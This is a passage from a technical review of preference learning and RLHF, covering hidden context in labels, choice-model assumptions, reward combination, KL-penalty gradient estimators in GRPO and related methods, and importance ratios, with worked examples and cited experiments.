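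Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another response. This ranking agrees with the average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses and their distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy users to leave out Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income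 students. Mentioning the grants slightly inconveniences the majority and greatly helps the rest, so it has a higher average reward than leaving them out but a lower Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to extreme views could also be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Unlike the average reward, a Borda count depends on which responses are compared. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. The first type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5. DPO also ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common. At 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest instead, even with unlimited data. To see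 how often this could happen with real opinions, the researchers estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option is sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top option in 136. For half of the affected questions, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation distance (the share of probability that has to move) was enough.

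Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps the labels anonymous but replaces each response's single reward with a distribution. In one version the distribution is normal, and the loss for a comparison is

−log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, response 1 is the preferred one, and μ and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation for each response. They tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which half the labels reflect one aim and half the other. The share of variation in reward that the text explained was 0.89 for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect the mixture. They then gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary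 reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of cases. A version that spread each reward over a set of fixed values, scored cautiously by its 1st percentile, did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

But adding s₁² and s₂² introduces a new independence assumption, because the sum is correct only if a person's rewards for the two responses are independent. Someone who likes long answers will tend to like both of two long answers, and that shared taste cancels when they compare them. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can consistently recover the variance of reward differences from anonymous labels, so the variances the method learns must depend partly on its assumed form. These variances may still be useful as warnings, as the jailbreak results suggest,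 but they don't measure how much people disagree.

### What labels linked to a person can recover

Knowing which labels came from the same person provides information that anonymous labels cannot, however many there are. In the 60/40 example, suppose everyone labels the pair twice, and each person's two answers are independent given their own reward. The probability that a person chooses y₁ both times is 0.466. If all labels were independent draws from the pooled probability, it would be 0.536² = 0.287. The difference, 0.179, is the variance across people in the probability of preferring y₁.

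Shirali and colleagues use this excess to correct DPO. They add a second-order term to the approximation of the pooled probability, which requires the variance of people's reward differences. They estimate this variance by dividing the excess by the squared slope of σ at the average difference. A model trained on linked labels for different pairs can predict how often a repeat would agree, so people don't have to label the same pair twice. In a synthetic test with 40 possible responses and three groups of people, ordinary DPO favored a compromise in the middle, while the average reward was higher for responses on either side. The corrected version moved towards those responses.

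The correction is designed for mild disagreement. In the 60/40 example, the formula gives a variance of 3.1, but the true value is 8.64, because σ is much flatter at +2 and −4 than at the average of −0.4. Shirali and colleagues' theory recommends multiplying the correction by one, but they got better results with a larger factor, possibly because of this kind of underestimate.

Shirali and colleagues also found a loss that is exactly right, provided someone from each of N equally common types labels every pair. It keeps only the unanimous pairs and applies −log σ(N × margin) to them. This works because of the identity that connects ADPO to DPO: given that N independent judgments agree, the log-odds of the direction they agree on equal the sum of the individual log-odds. Five people can represent the 60/40 population, three with a reward difference of +2 and two with −4. All five choose y₁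 with probability 0.00022 and y₂ with probability 0.00163. The log of that ratio is −2, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −0.4. But the five agree on only about one pair in 540, so the method discards nearly all the labels. They prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference must ignore every pair on which people disagree.

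When Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with this loss on simulated preferences about length, the reward model's agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the training data, they drew new labels from the three simulated types until all three agreed, so every pair ended up with a usable label. With real labelers, some pairs would have no usable label, and the comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't count the extra labels. They also suggest a more practical method, which is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the data with the average and then run DPO. This uses all the labels but requires knowing the types and training several models.

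More labels per person don't help if the method ignores who gave them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a factor κ multiplies utility differences before σ is applied. (The paper calls this factor β, but it is not the KL weight.) If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about κ/2 in some population. At κ = 10, the best policy could therefore have about five times the average utility of the one a method finds. RLHF does worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about κ with no limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, and can grow exponentially in κ with a limit. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed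 policy beats more than half the time, achieves the κ/2 bound in both settings. These are worst cases over all populations, so they don't predict the loss of utility on a typical dataset.

The κ/2 bound still applies to both methods when each person gives several comparisons. But many repeats of each comparison by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, and anyone with such data for everyone could average their utilities. The repeats must be independent draws given the person's utilities, because a labeler who remembers the first answer and repeats it reveals nothing about the strength of the preference. Gölz and colleagues allow a user's answers to be correlated, even perfectly when the same pair comes up twice.

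### Options that resemble each other

Choosing from three or more responses brings in an assumption that a comparison of two cannot violate. Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of picking one response over another are the same whatever other options are on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):

P(y picked from S) / P(y′ picked from S) is the same for every set S that contains both y and y′.

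Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the relative odds of choosing between two responses don't depend on which other responses are available. It follows if each labeler picks the response with the highest sum of a shared reward and a personal taste, where the tastes for different responses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution. However, tastes for similar responses are not independent. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) gives an example in which each response is a guess at someone's favorite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" are each chosen half the time. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at a half and split the other half between "cat" and "feline". Under IIA, if the three responses have equal rewards, each is chosen a third of the time.

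Fitting a model with this independence property to people's choices can reverse their preference between two responses. Xu and colleagues consider three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. People are indifferent between y₁ and y₂, but 60% prefer either of these to y₃, while the other 40% prefer y₃. Given all three, people choose y₁ and y₂ 30% of the time each, and y₃ 40% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore log(4/3) higher for y₃ than for y₁, although most people prefer y₁. The fit is correct when people choose between only two responses.

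Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices to pairs might be more robust. That depends on what the labelers provide, as the same example shows if people rank y₁ and y₂ in random order.

| Data and loss | Fitted probability that y₁ beats y₃ |
|---|---|
| One pick from three, fitted directly | 0.43 |
| One pick from three, converted to "winner beats each loser" pairs | 0.43 |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce likelihood | 0.67 |
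| Full rankings, split into all pairs | 0.60 |
| True preference | 0.60 |

Converting single picks into pairs doesn't help, because a pick of y₂ contains no information about y₁ against y₃, so the majority's votes remain divided. A full ranking includes that comparison, and splitting the ranking into pairs gives the correct answer. The Plackett–Luce likelihood puts the responses in the right order but overstates the preference. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that it gives more precise estimates, but those estimates are biased when similar responses share support, which is a good argument for InstructGPT's split.

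Xu and colleagues prove that, in a model with two kinds of response, the reversal happens for both DPO and reward learning whenever the majority's share of the population is smaller than the average share of options that are of its preferred kind, counting only sets that include both kinds. In their simulations, 60% of people prefer the first kind, and the starting model produces it 80% of the time. In sets of four that include both kinds, the first kind then makes up 66% of the options on average but wins only 60% of the choices, so each response of that kind looks worse than average. The problem therefore gets worse when the starting model already produces mostly what people want. The trained policies almost always produced the less popular kind, partly because the training objective multiplies the reward by the size of the dataset, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty as data accumulate.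 With a fixed β of 1, the error of log(4/3) would raise the odds of y₃ over y₁ by a third.

An experiment reproduced the reversal with a reward model based on PaLM 2 XXS, Google's smallest PaLM 2 model, using answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, 70% of whom wanted an informative answer. Trained on pairs, the reward model predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. When each set instead held one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated labelers still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided mix of answers, so it shows that the failure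 can occur in a real network but not how common it is.

Some losses can fail in this way even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the diversity of preferences, uses a response's log-probability as its reward. Sampling from the policy is then like choosing from all possible responses, and IIA keeps the odds between any two the same as in their pairwise comparison. If 60% of people prefer an idea that can be phrased in 10 ways to one that can be phrased in 100, matching the pairwise odds gives the popular idea a total probability of only 0.13. DPO avoids this by measuring each response's probability relative to the reference model's, which is already divided among the phrasings.

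In voting theory, IIA refers to a different property, which using only pairwise comparisons does not guarantee. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), an RLHF policy trained on preferences between options R and B almost always chose B, the majority's favorite. Once the dataset also included a third option, G, the policy gave nearly all its probability to R. This happened because the data pooled people who disagree, and adding G changed the Borda counts. A policy trained by maximal lotteries, the voting rule that corresponds to Nash learning, chose B in both cases.

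### Adding rewards for different attributes

Developers who want a model to be both helpful and harmless often train a reward model for each and add the two rewards, perhaps with weights. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask when such a sum means "good on both". They call a response good on an attribute if a labeler would prefer it to a reference response with reward r_ref. By Bradley–Terry, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). The policy they aim for multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by P(good)^(1/β). Comparing this with the closed-form optimum of RLHF shows that the reward to maximize is log P(good). For several attributes, they therefore use

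u(x,y) = Σ log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_ref,i(x)), summed over the attributes i.

Adding the log probabilities that a response is good on each attribute gives the log of their product. That product equals the probability that the response is good on every attribute if the judgments are independent given the prompt and the response. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across responses, because the assumption applies only to the remaining uncertainty about how labelers would judge a particular response.

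In one of their examples, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both attributes, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both, so RLHF treats them as equally good. The transformed sum favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. The raw sums tie because, by the identity for unanimous judgments and under the same independence assumption, each is the log of P(good on both)/P(bad on both), and that ratio is 81 for both responses. Adding raw rewards therefore credits a response as much for being unlikely to fail on both attributes as for being likely to succeed on both.

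How much the independence assumption matters depends on the probabilities. Without it, the chance of being good on both can lie anywhere in the range shown.

| Helpful | Harmless | Both, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.446 | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 |

The assumption makes little difference for the two responses in the example, but it matters for responses that divide labelers. Suppose half the labelers find a detailed answer to a question about drugs helpful, and the same half find it harmful. Nobody finds it both helpful and harmless, yet the formula gives it 0.25. If 40% of labelers find another answer both helpful and harmless, and the rest find it neither, that answer gets 0.16, so training would favor the answer that satisfies nobody. Because the prompt and response are fixed, this correlation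 comes from differences between labelers, which pooled data don't show. Where everyone agrees, the probabilities are close to zero or one, and the independence assumption hardly matters.

The reference response is also essential, because shifting a reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes the optimum when log σ is then applied. Wang and colleagues found that subtracting the reference without applying log σ made no difference, and that applying log σ without subtracting a reference for each prompt hurt performance. The reference levels also replace the weights as the way to balance attributes. If one attribute's reference level is lowered, that attribute counts as good enough at a lower reward, and training concentrates on the other.

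They tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both attributes. Adding the transformed rewards gave more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. It also gave more wins when they picked the best of several samples instead of training. They attribute this gain, and the gain from training near the starting model, mainly to the "good on both" effect, since there is little room to exploit errors in the reward near the starting model. The gap was much larger far from the starting model, because log σ flattens at high rewards and so removes most of the incentive to exploit such errors.

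The tests support the transformed sum as a way to get balanced responses, but they don't test independence. A separate reward model scored each attribute, and a win meant passing two fixed thresholds, so the results didn't depend on whether the same labelers found a response both helpful and harmless. Testing independence would require the same person to judge the same response on both attributes, but labelers in the dataset compared responses on one attribute at a time.

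## The KL penalty: splitting it before or after taking the gradient

The KL penalty splits exactly into a sum over tokens when the policy generates the prefixes, but updating the policy also changes which prefixes it generates. Some training code differentiates each token's KL divergence with its prefix held fixed, which omits part of the gradient. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, normally works this way. The omission barely matters in the two-token example, and experiments on language models have had mixed results on whether restoring the missing part helps.

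### What a fixed prefix leaves out

Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t, log(π(y_t|prefix)/π_ref(y_t|prefix)). The KL divergence for a whole response is the expected value of ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T when the policy generates the response. A change in the policy changes the log-ratios, but this contributes nothing on average, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. It also changes how often each response occurs, and the whole gradient comes from there. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive it as

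∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π(y_t|prefix) ], summed over all tokens t.

The log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out because the choice of y_t can't affect them. Differentiating each token's KL with its prefix fixed gives the same formula with only ℓ_t in the brackets, so it omits the log-ratios of later tokens. *GR-OPD* (2026) traces this decomposition to MiniLLM, a 2024 method by Gu and colleagues for training a small model to imitate a large one.

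In the two-token example, let p be the probability that the first token is A, and keep the second-token probabilities at their optimal values. The second token then has a KL of 0.131 after A and zero after B, so the derivative of the total KL with respect to p is

log(p/(1 − p)) + 0.131.

At the optimum, p is 0.8 and the derivative is 1.386 + 0.131 = 1.517. The expected reward is also 1.517 higher after A than after B, so with β = 1 the reward and the penalty balance. If the code drops the 0.131, they balance only when log(p/(1 − p)) reaches 1.517, at p = 0.820. The probability of AA rises from 0.600 to 0.615, and the score on the RLHF objective falls from 0.916 to 0.915.

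The omitted part would have been zero if the second token had diverged equally from the reference after A and after B. A longer response adds terms to the omitted sum, but their effect depends on how much the later divergence varies with the current choice. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the resulting preference for tokens after which the two models agree a "future agreement bias". It is a bias only relative to the token-level gradient. If the goal is to penalize the KL divergence of whole responses, this preference is part of the objective.

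The main reason to drop the later terms is that summing hundreds of log-ratios into a single token's weight makes that weight vary a lot between samples. According to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the worst-case bound on the variance grows with the fourth power of the response length for the full gradient, but only with the square for the local one. A compromise is to multiply each later log-ratio by a further factor γ, where γ = 0 gives the local gradient and γ = 1 the full one. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the local version as a useful update for prefixes already collected, but argues against calling it an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level gradient.

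### Three estimators and their derivatives

Computing the exact KL at a prefix takes both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. Most training code therefore estimates it from the one token that the policy sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared the estimators that people now call k1, k2 and k3. With w = π_ref/π for the sampled token,

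k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)²/2

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio. It is correct on average, but Amini and colleagues point out that it is very noisy and can be negative, even though the KL divergence never is. The second is never negative and less noisy, but slightly wrong on average. The third adds w − 1 to k1, which cancels much of the noise. The estimate stays correct on average because w − 1 averages zero under the policy.

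Schulman's post is about approximating the value of the KL. Differentiating an estimate raises a separate problem, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled token as fixed, even though the policy determines how often each token is sampled. The table shows the effect at the second token of the example, after a first A, where A has probability 0.75 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference. The last column is the average derivative with respect to the policy's probability of A.

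| | Value if A | Value if B | Average value | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | – | – | 0.131 | 1.099 |
| k1 | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.131 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.122 | 1.099 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 0.307 | 0.131 | 1.333 |

The two estimators with the right value have the wrong derivative, and k2 has the right derivative but the wrong value. Differentiating k1 gives ∇log π, which averages zero, so k1 in a loss adds noise and no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives the log-ratio times ∇log π, which is the local gradient from the previous section. The derivative of k3 is the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the reference first. Most of the literature calls this the forward KL and the usual penalty, with the policy first, the reverse KL. (Tang and Munos use the names the other way round.)

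Tang and Munos call k3's regularizing effect "completely incidental". The effect comes entirely from the term w − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the estimate correct on average but multiplies the penalty's gradient by λ. Setting λ to zero would therefore make the estimate noisier and also remove the penalty from training.

The results above are for estimators applied to one token at a time. Applying k2 once to the whole response, by squaring the sum of the log-ratios, gives the full gradient, including the later terms, whereas squaring each log-ratio before adding gives only the local gradient. For k3, this choice also changes the target. Applied to whole responses, k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL between the two models' response distributions. Applied per token, it averages forward KLs over prefixes that the policy wrote, whereas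 the sequence-level forward KL requires prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the per-token version is not even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. TDPO's loss also contains forward KLs, but those follow from its derivation.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style RLHF, as used for InstructGPT, subtracts β times the log-ratio (k1) from the reward. Like any other reward, this penalty is a constant in the code and is not differentiated. The reinforcement learning algorithm multiplies it by ∇log π, which supplies the part of the gradient that automatic differentiation misses. If each token gets credit for all later rewards without discounting, k1 in the reward gives the full gradient on average.

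GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. It keeps the KL penalty separate from the advantage. For each token, it adds k3, an estimate of the KL, directly to the loss and differentiates it.

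Following the average gradient from the reference policy until training settles gives these results in the two-token example.

| Estimator and placement | First token A | AA | Score on the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.916 |
| k2 per token in the loss | 0.820 | 0.615 | 0.915 |
| k3 per token in the loss (GRPO) | 0.766 | 0.552 | 0.911 |
| k1 in the loss | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
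| k3 in the reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.405 |

GRPO's penalty is the stronger one here, because the derivative of the forward KL grows faster as the policy moves away from a uniform reference. In the last row, using k3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, even though k3 is a good estimate of the KL and the reward is the right place for k1. After a first A, the penalty's derivative is −0.235 instead of 1.099. This happens because k3 is large and positive for a token that the policy has made much rarer than it was in the reference, so penalizing the reward by k3 makes that token rarer still. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss fixes this, because the two errors cancel and leave the full reverse-KL gradient.

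Moving GRPO's penalty into the reward does not work either, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when rewards are simply right or wrong, it maximizes 2 arcsin √p rather than p, the probability of a correct answer. A penalty added before this division alters both the mean and the standard deviation, and so changes the objective. For example, when every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by their KL penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty's coefficient β, so the penalty has the same strength however small β is.

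The alternative, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the original rewards, then subtracts β times the sum of log-ratios over the current and all later tokens. This restores the full gradient of the penalty and takes about ten lines of code, since the trainer already has the log-ratios.

### Experiments that favor the full gradient

Tang and Munos compared the estimators in two settings. They first trained Llama 3 8B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for matching the correct answer. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the reverse-KL estimator reached about the same reward for a given KL, as expected, because the two divergences have nearly the same gradient when the policy is close to the reference.

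The second experiment removed the reward and trained an 8B model only to reduce its initially large KL divergence from a 70B model. Differentiating k3 per token made little progress. The local reverse-KL gradient reduced the divergence, and the full gradient reduced it faster, particularly with variance reduction. The outcome measure was the KL itself, so the results show which gradient best minimizes the sequence-level KL but provide little evidence about whether the student got better at math.

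*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four values of β between 0.05 and 1, always sampling from the current policy. With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values, and Qwen's at some. With k3 in the reward, both models partly or completely collapsed at every value. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

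Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were higher by a relative average of 6.2% on two math benchmarks and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were 15.9% higher on math and 3.7% higher on science. In a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1, k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone. This suggests that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

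It is harder to say which feature of the gradient made the difference, because GRPO's version both uses the forward KL and leaves out the later terms. Testing k2 would have separated the two, but Shah and colleagues excluded it. Comparing the placements at equal β is also a problem, because k3 in the loss may pull harder at the same β, as it does in the two-token example. Raising β made performance worse with either placement, so a smaller β might close some of the gap. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no KL penalty did best.

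Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 math problems and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Putting the KL penalty in the reward before GRPO's normalization made all three models collapse. Averaging their results over the six benchmarks gives the following percentages.

| Model | No KL penalty | Local penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
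| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO did better on all six benchmarks with the largest model. With the middle-sized 4B model, the local penalty scored higher on four. Two of these were sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 (46.5 against 41.1) and AIME 2025 (50.9 against 42.2), and its lead on the other two was less than half a point. The 4B results suggest that the later terms, which the local penalty omits, are not always valuable.

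The baseline for the largest model also looks weak. With the local penalty, that model scored 22.0% on AIME 2025, less than half the 4B model's score with the same method and barely above its own score before training. Some of FRPO's ten-point lead may therefore reflect a baseline run that went badly. The published standard deviations come from resampling, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

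### Experiments that favor the local gradient

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue for deliberately using the local gradient to train reasoning models. They reason that these models produce long responses and have reliable rewards, and that the full gradient penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its scores over seven datasets. In several runs, they replaced the fixed reference policy with a moving average of the policy's past weights.

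| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9 |
| WARP: full gradient, moving reference | 10.6 |
| GRPO: k3 in the loss, fixed reference | 31.2 |
| GRPO with a moving reference | 34.8 |
| The same, with top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| The same, with top-k reverse KL and an added bias | 42.5 |
| The same, with top-k forward KL | 42.3 |

Zhang and Ba take the gap between WARP and GRPO as evidence for token-level KL. But WARP is a separate algorithm, and it hardly learned in this test, so its low score may not be due to the later log-ratios alone. A fairer test would add those log-ratios to the GRPO run with a moving reference, as FRPO does with a fixed reference.

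The lower rows of the table are more informative. A top-k estimator computes the KL exactly for the k most likely tokens and samples one token to represent the rest. On-policy, k3 in the loss has the same average gradient as the exact forward KL at each token, so the rise from 34.8% to 42.3% probably comes mostly from lower noise. This indirectly supports the local gradient, because restoring the later terms would add noise.

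Zhang and Ba found that the unbiased top-k reverse KL did much worse than the forward KL until they put back the bias that their correction removes. This bias moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest, which keeps the model's output more varied. Better results thus seem to depend on preserving variety, which the forward KL does without the bias. In contrast, Yao and colleagues found that the reverse KL worked better for their 1.7B model, and suggest that the forward KL kept its output too varied for math. A gradient that is wrong for the stated objective can still give a better model if that objective allows too much or too little variety for the task.

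GRPO's form, k3 in the loss, also did not harm stability in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs. Qwen3-4B was unstable on a number puzzle when trained without a KL penalty on data from older versions of the policy. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it, though neither gives the exact gradient in that setting, where a correction would need importance ratios. On math, with Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the reward still produced the better final model.

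### Fitting the optimum by regression

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes KLPO, a method that avoids differentiating through sampling. It penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the data, rather than from a fixed reference. At the optimum, β times the log-ratio equals the reward minus a normalizing term. KLPO fits that equation to stored responses by least squares, so it needs no importance ratios.

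Here the split comes before the gradient and changes the target. The equation can be written once for the whole response, or at every token with the advantage under the data-generating policy replacing the reward. The token-level version, like TDPO, has a one-step improvement as its target instead of the response-level optimum.

With the token-level target, however, squaring each token's error and then adding has the same expected result as adding the errors and then squaring. The normalizing term makes each error average to zero given its prefix, so the products of errors at different tokens also average to zero. The log-ratios in k2 don't average to zero, so the order matters there. Approximations of KLPO's normalizing term that take less compute can leave errors that don't average to zero, and then the two versions may again train towards different policies. Zhang proves these results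 but leaves large-scale experiments for later.

### Whose prefixes to use

Distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, raises the same question, with the teacher in place of the reference and no reward. The exact split samples prefixes from the divergence's first argument, so sequence-level reverse KL needs text from the student and sequence-level forward KL needs text from the teacher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that applying per-token reverse KL to the teacher's text, or per-token forward KL to the student's, generally matches neither sequence-level divergence.

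GRPO's penalty has this mismatch, because it uses a forward KL at each token but takes the prefixes from the policy. At the optimum of the two-token example, the forward KLs add up to 0.338 over the policy's prefixes and 0.295 over the reference's. Only 0.295 is the forward KL between the two response distributions.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, recommend starting from a token-level objective instead. One can then choose the divergence and the source of the prefixes independently, and test the effect of each. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6B student on math problems, using each divergence with each source of prefixes, and measured the student's entropy, or how spread out its next-token probabilities are. For every teacher, the forward KL raised the entropy and the reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text raised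 the entropy slightly, with an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence.

On-policy distillation has a reputation for making models' outputs less varied, and these results point to the reverse KL usually used with it as the cause. Each curve comes from a single training run, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

The distinction matters in practice for self-distillation, where the teacher is the student itself with extra feedback about the task. The feedback makes the teacher more certain, which lowers the student's entropy. When Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B this way on chemistry questions, the reverse KL made the entropy collapse, while an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL kept it stable. Someone who justified training on the student's text from a sequence-level reverse KL would have to use the reverse KL, despite this collapse. Zucchet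 and Linderman add that one published self-distillation method is described as using the reverse KL, although its code uses the forward KL.

When the student writes the text, standard practice still holds the prefixes fixed while differentiating, even though updating the student changes which prefixes it tends to write. The updates therefore need not follow the gradient of any objective, including the token-level one that Zucchet and Linderman start from. When a fixed teacher writes the text, holding the prefixes fixed omits nothing from the gradient, because updating the student does not change what the teacher writes.

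## Importance ratios: one for the response or one for each token

In reinforcement learning, developers often generate a large batch of responses and split it into several updates to use their hardware fully, so every update after the first relies on samples from a slightly older policy. They correct for this by weighting each sample by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. When the reward is for a whole response, the exact ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. PPO and GRPO use each token's own ratio instead. This approximation works while the two policies stay close, but they must be closer for longer responses.

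### The exact weight

Let μ be the policy that wrote the responses, and let ρ_t be the ratio for token t, π(y_t|prefix)/μ(y_t|prefix). By the chain rule,

E[R(y)], with y from π = E[ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T · R(y)], with y from μ.

In the two-token example, suppose the uniform reference generated the responses and the current policy is the RLHF optimum. AA has a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for its first token and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for its second, so its weight is 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4. Weighting all four responses this way gives an average reward of 1.214, the correct value for the current policy.

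Weighting each response by the product of its token ratios gives an unbiased estimate, but Li and Liu (2025) point out that the product's variance can grow exponentially with response length. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently around one with a standard deviation of 0.03. For responses of 10,000 tokens, a few very large weights dominate the average, and 10,000 responses carry about as much information as one unweighted sample.

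PPO avoids the product by giving each token its own term,

min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t),

where A_t is the token's advantage and ε is often about 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the gradient stops once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. If it is negative, the gradient stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. GRPO uses the same formula.

### Token ratios as a first-order approximation

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain why token ratios can work for a reward given to the whole response. Write each ratio as 1 + δ_t. Multiplying out the product gives

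Π(1 + δ_t) = 1 + Σ δ_t + (products of two or more δs).

If the δs are small enough, one can drop the products. The gradient of what remains, multiplied by the reward and averaged over samples from μ, is

E[ Σ ρ_t · R(y) · ∇log π(y_t|prefix) ],

which is the policy gradient with token ratios. When π equals μ, every δ is zero and this gradient is exact.

The approximation holds only if the sum of the δs is small, which is a stronger condition than each δ being small. With 1,000 tokens and every ratio at 1.01, the first-order terms add up to 10, but the products of pairs add up to 50. The last column of the table shows the drawback of using the exact product instead, calculated with the standard deviation of 0.03 from above.

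| Tokens | Exact product, every ratio 1.01 | First-order value | Effective share of samples with the exact product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2 | 91% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 11 | 41% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³ | 101 | 0.01% |

A response in which every ratio is 1.01 is unusual, because at each prefix the ratios average one under μ. But token-level clipping would not clip any of its tokens, since 1.01 is well inside the usual range.

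In the two-token example, the first-order weights give an average reward of 1.131 instead of 1.214. The error arises because token ratios correct the choice made at each stored prefix but not how often each prefix occurs, which still follows μ. The improved choice after a first A adds 0.275 to the reward. The approximation weights this gain by 0.5, the probability that μ starts with A, instead of 0.8, the probability that the current policy does.

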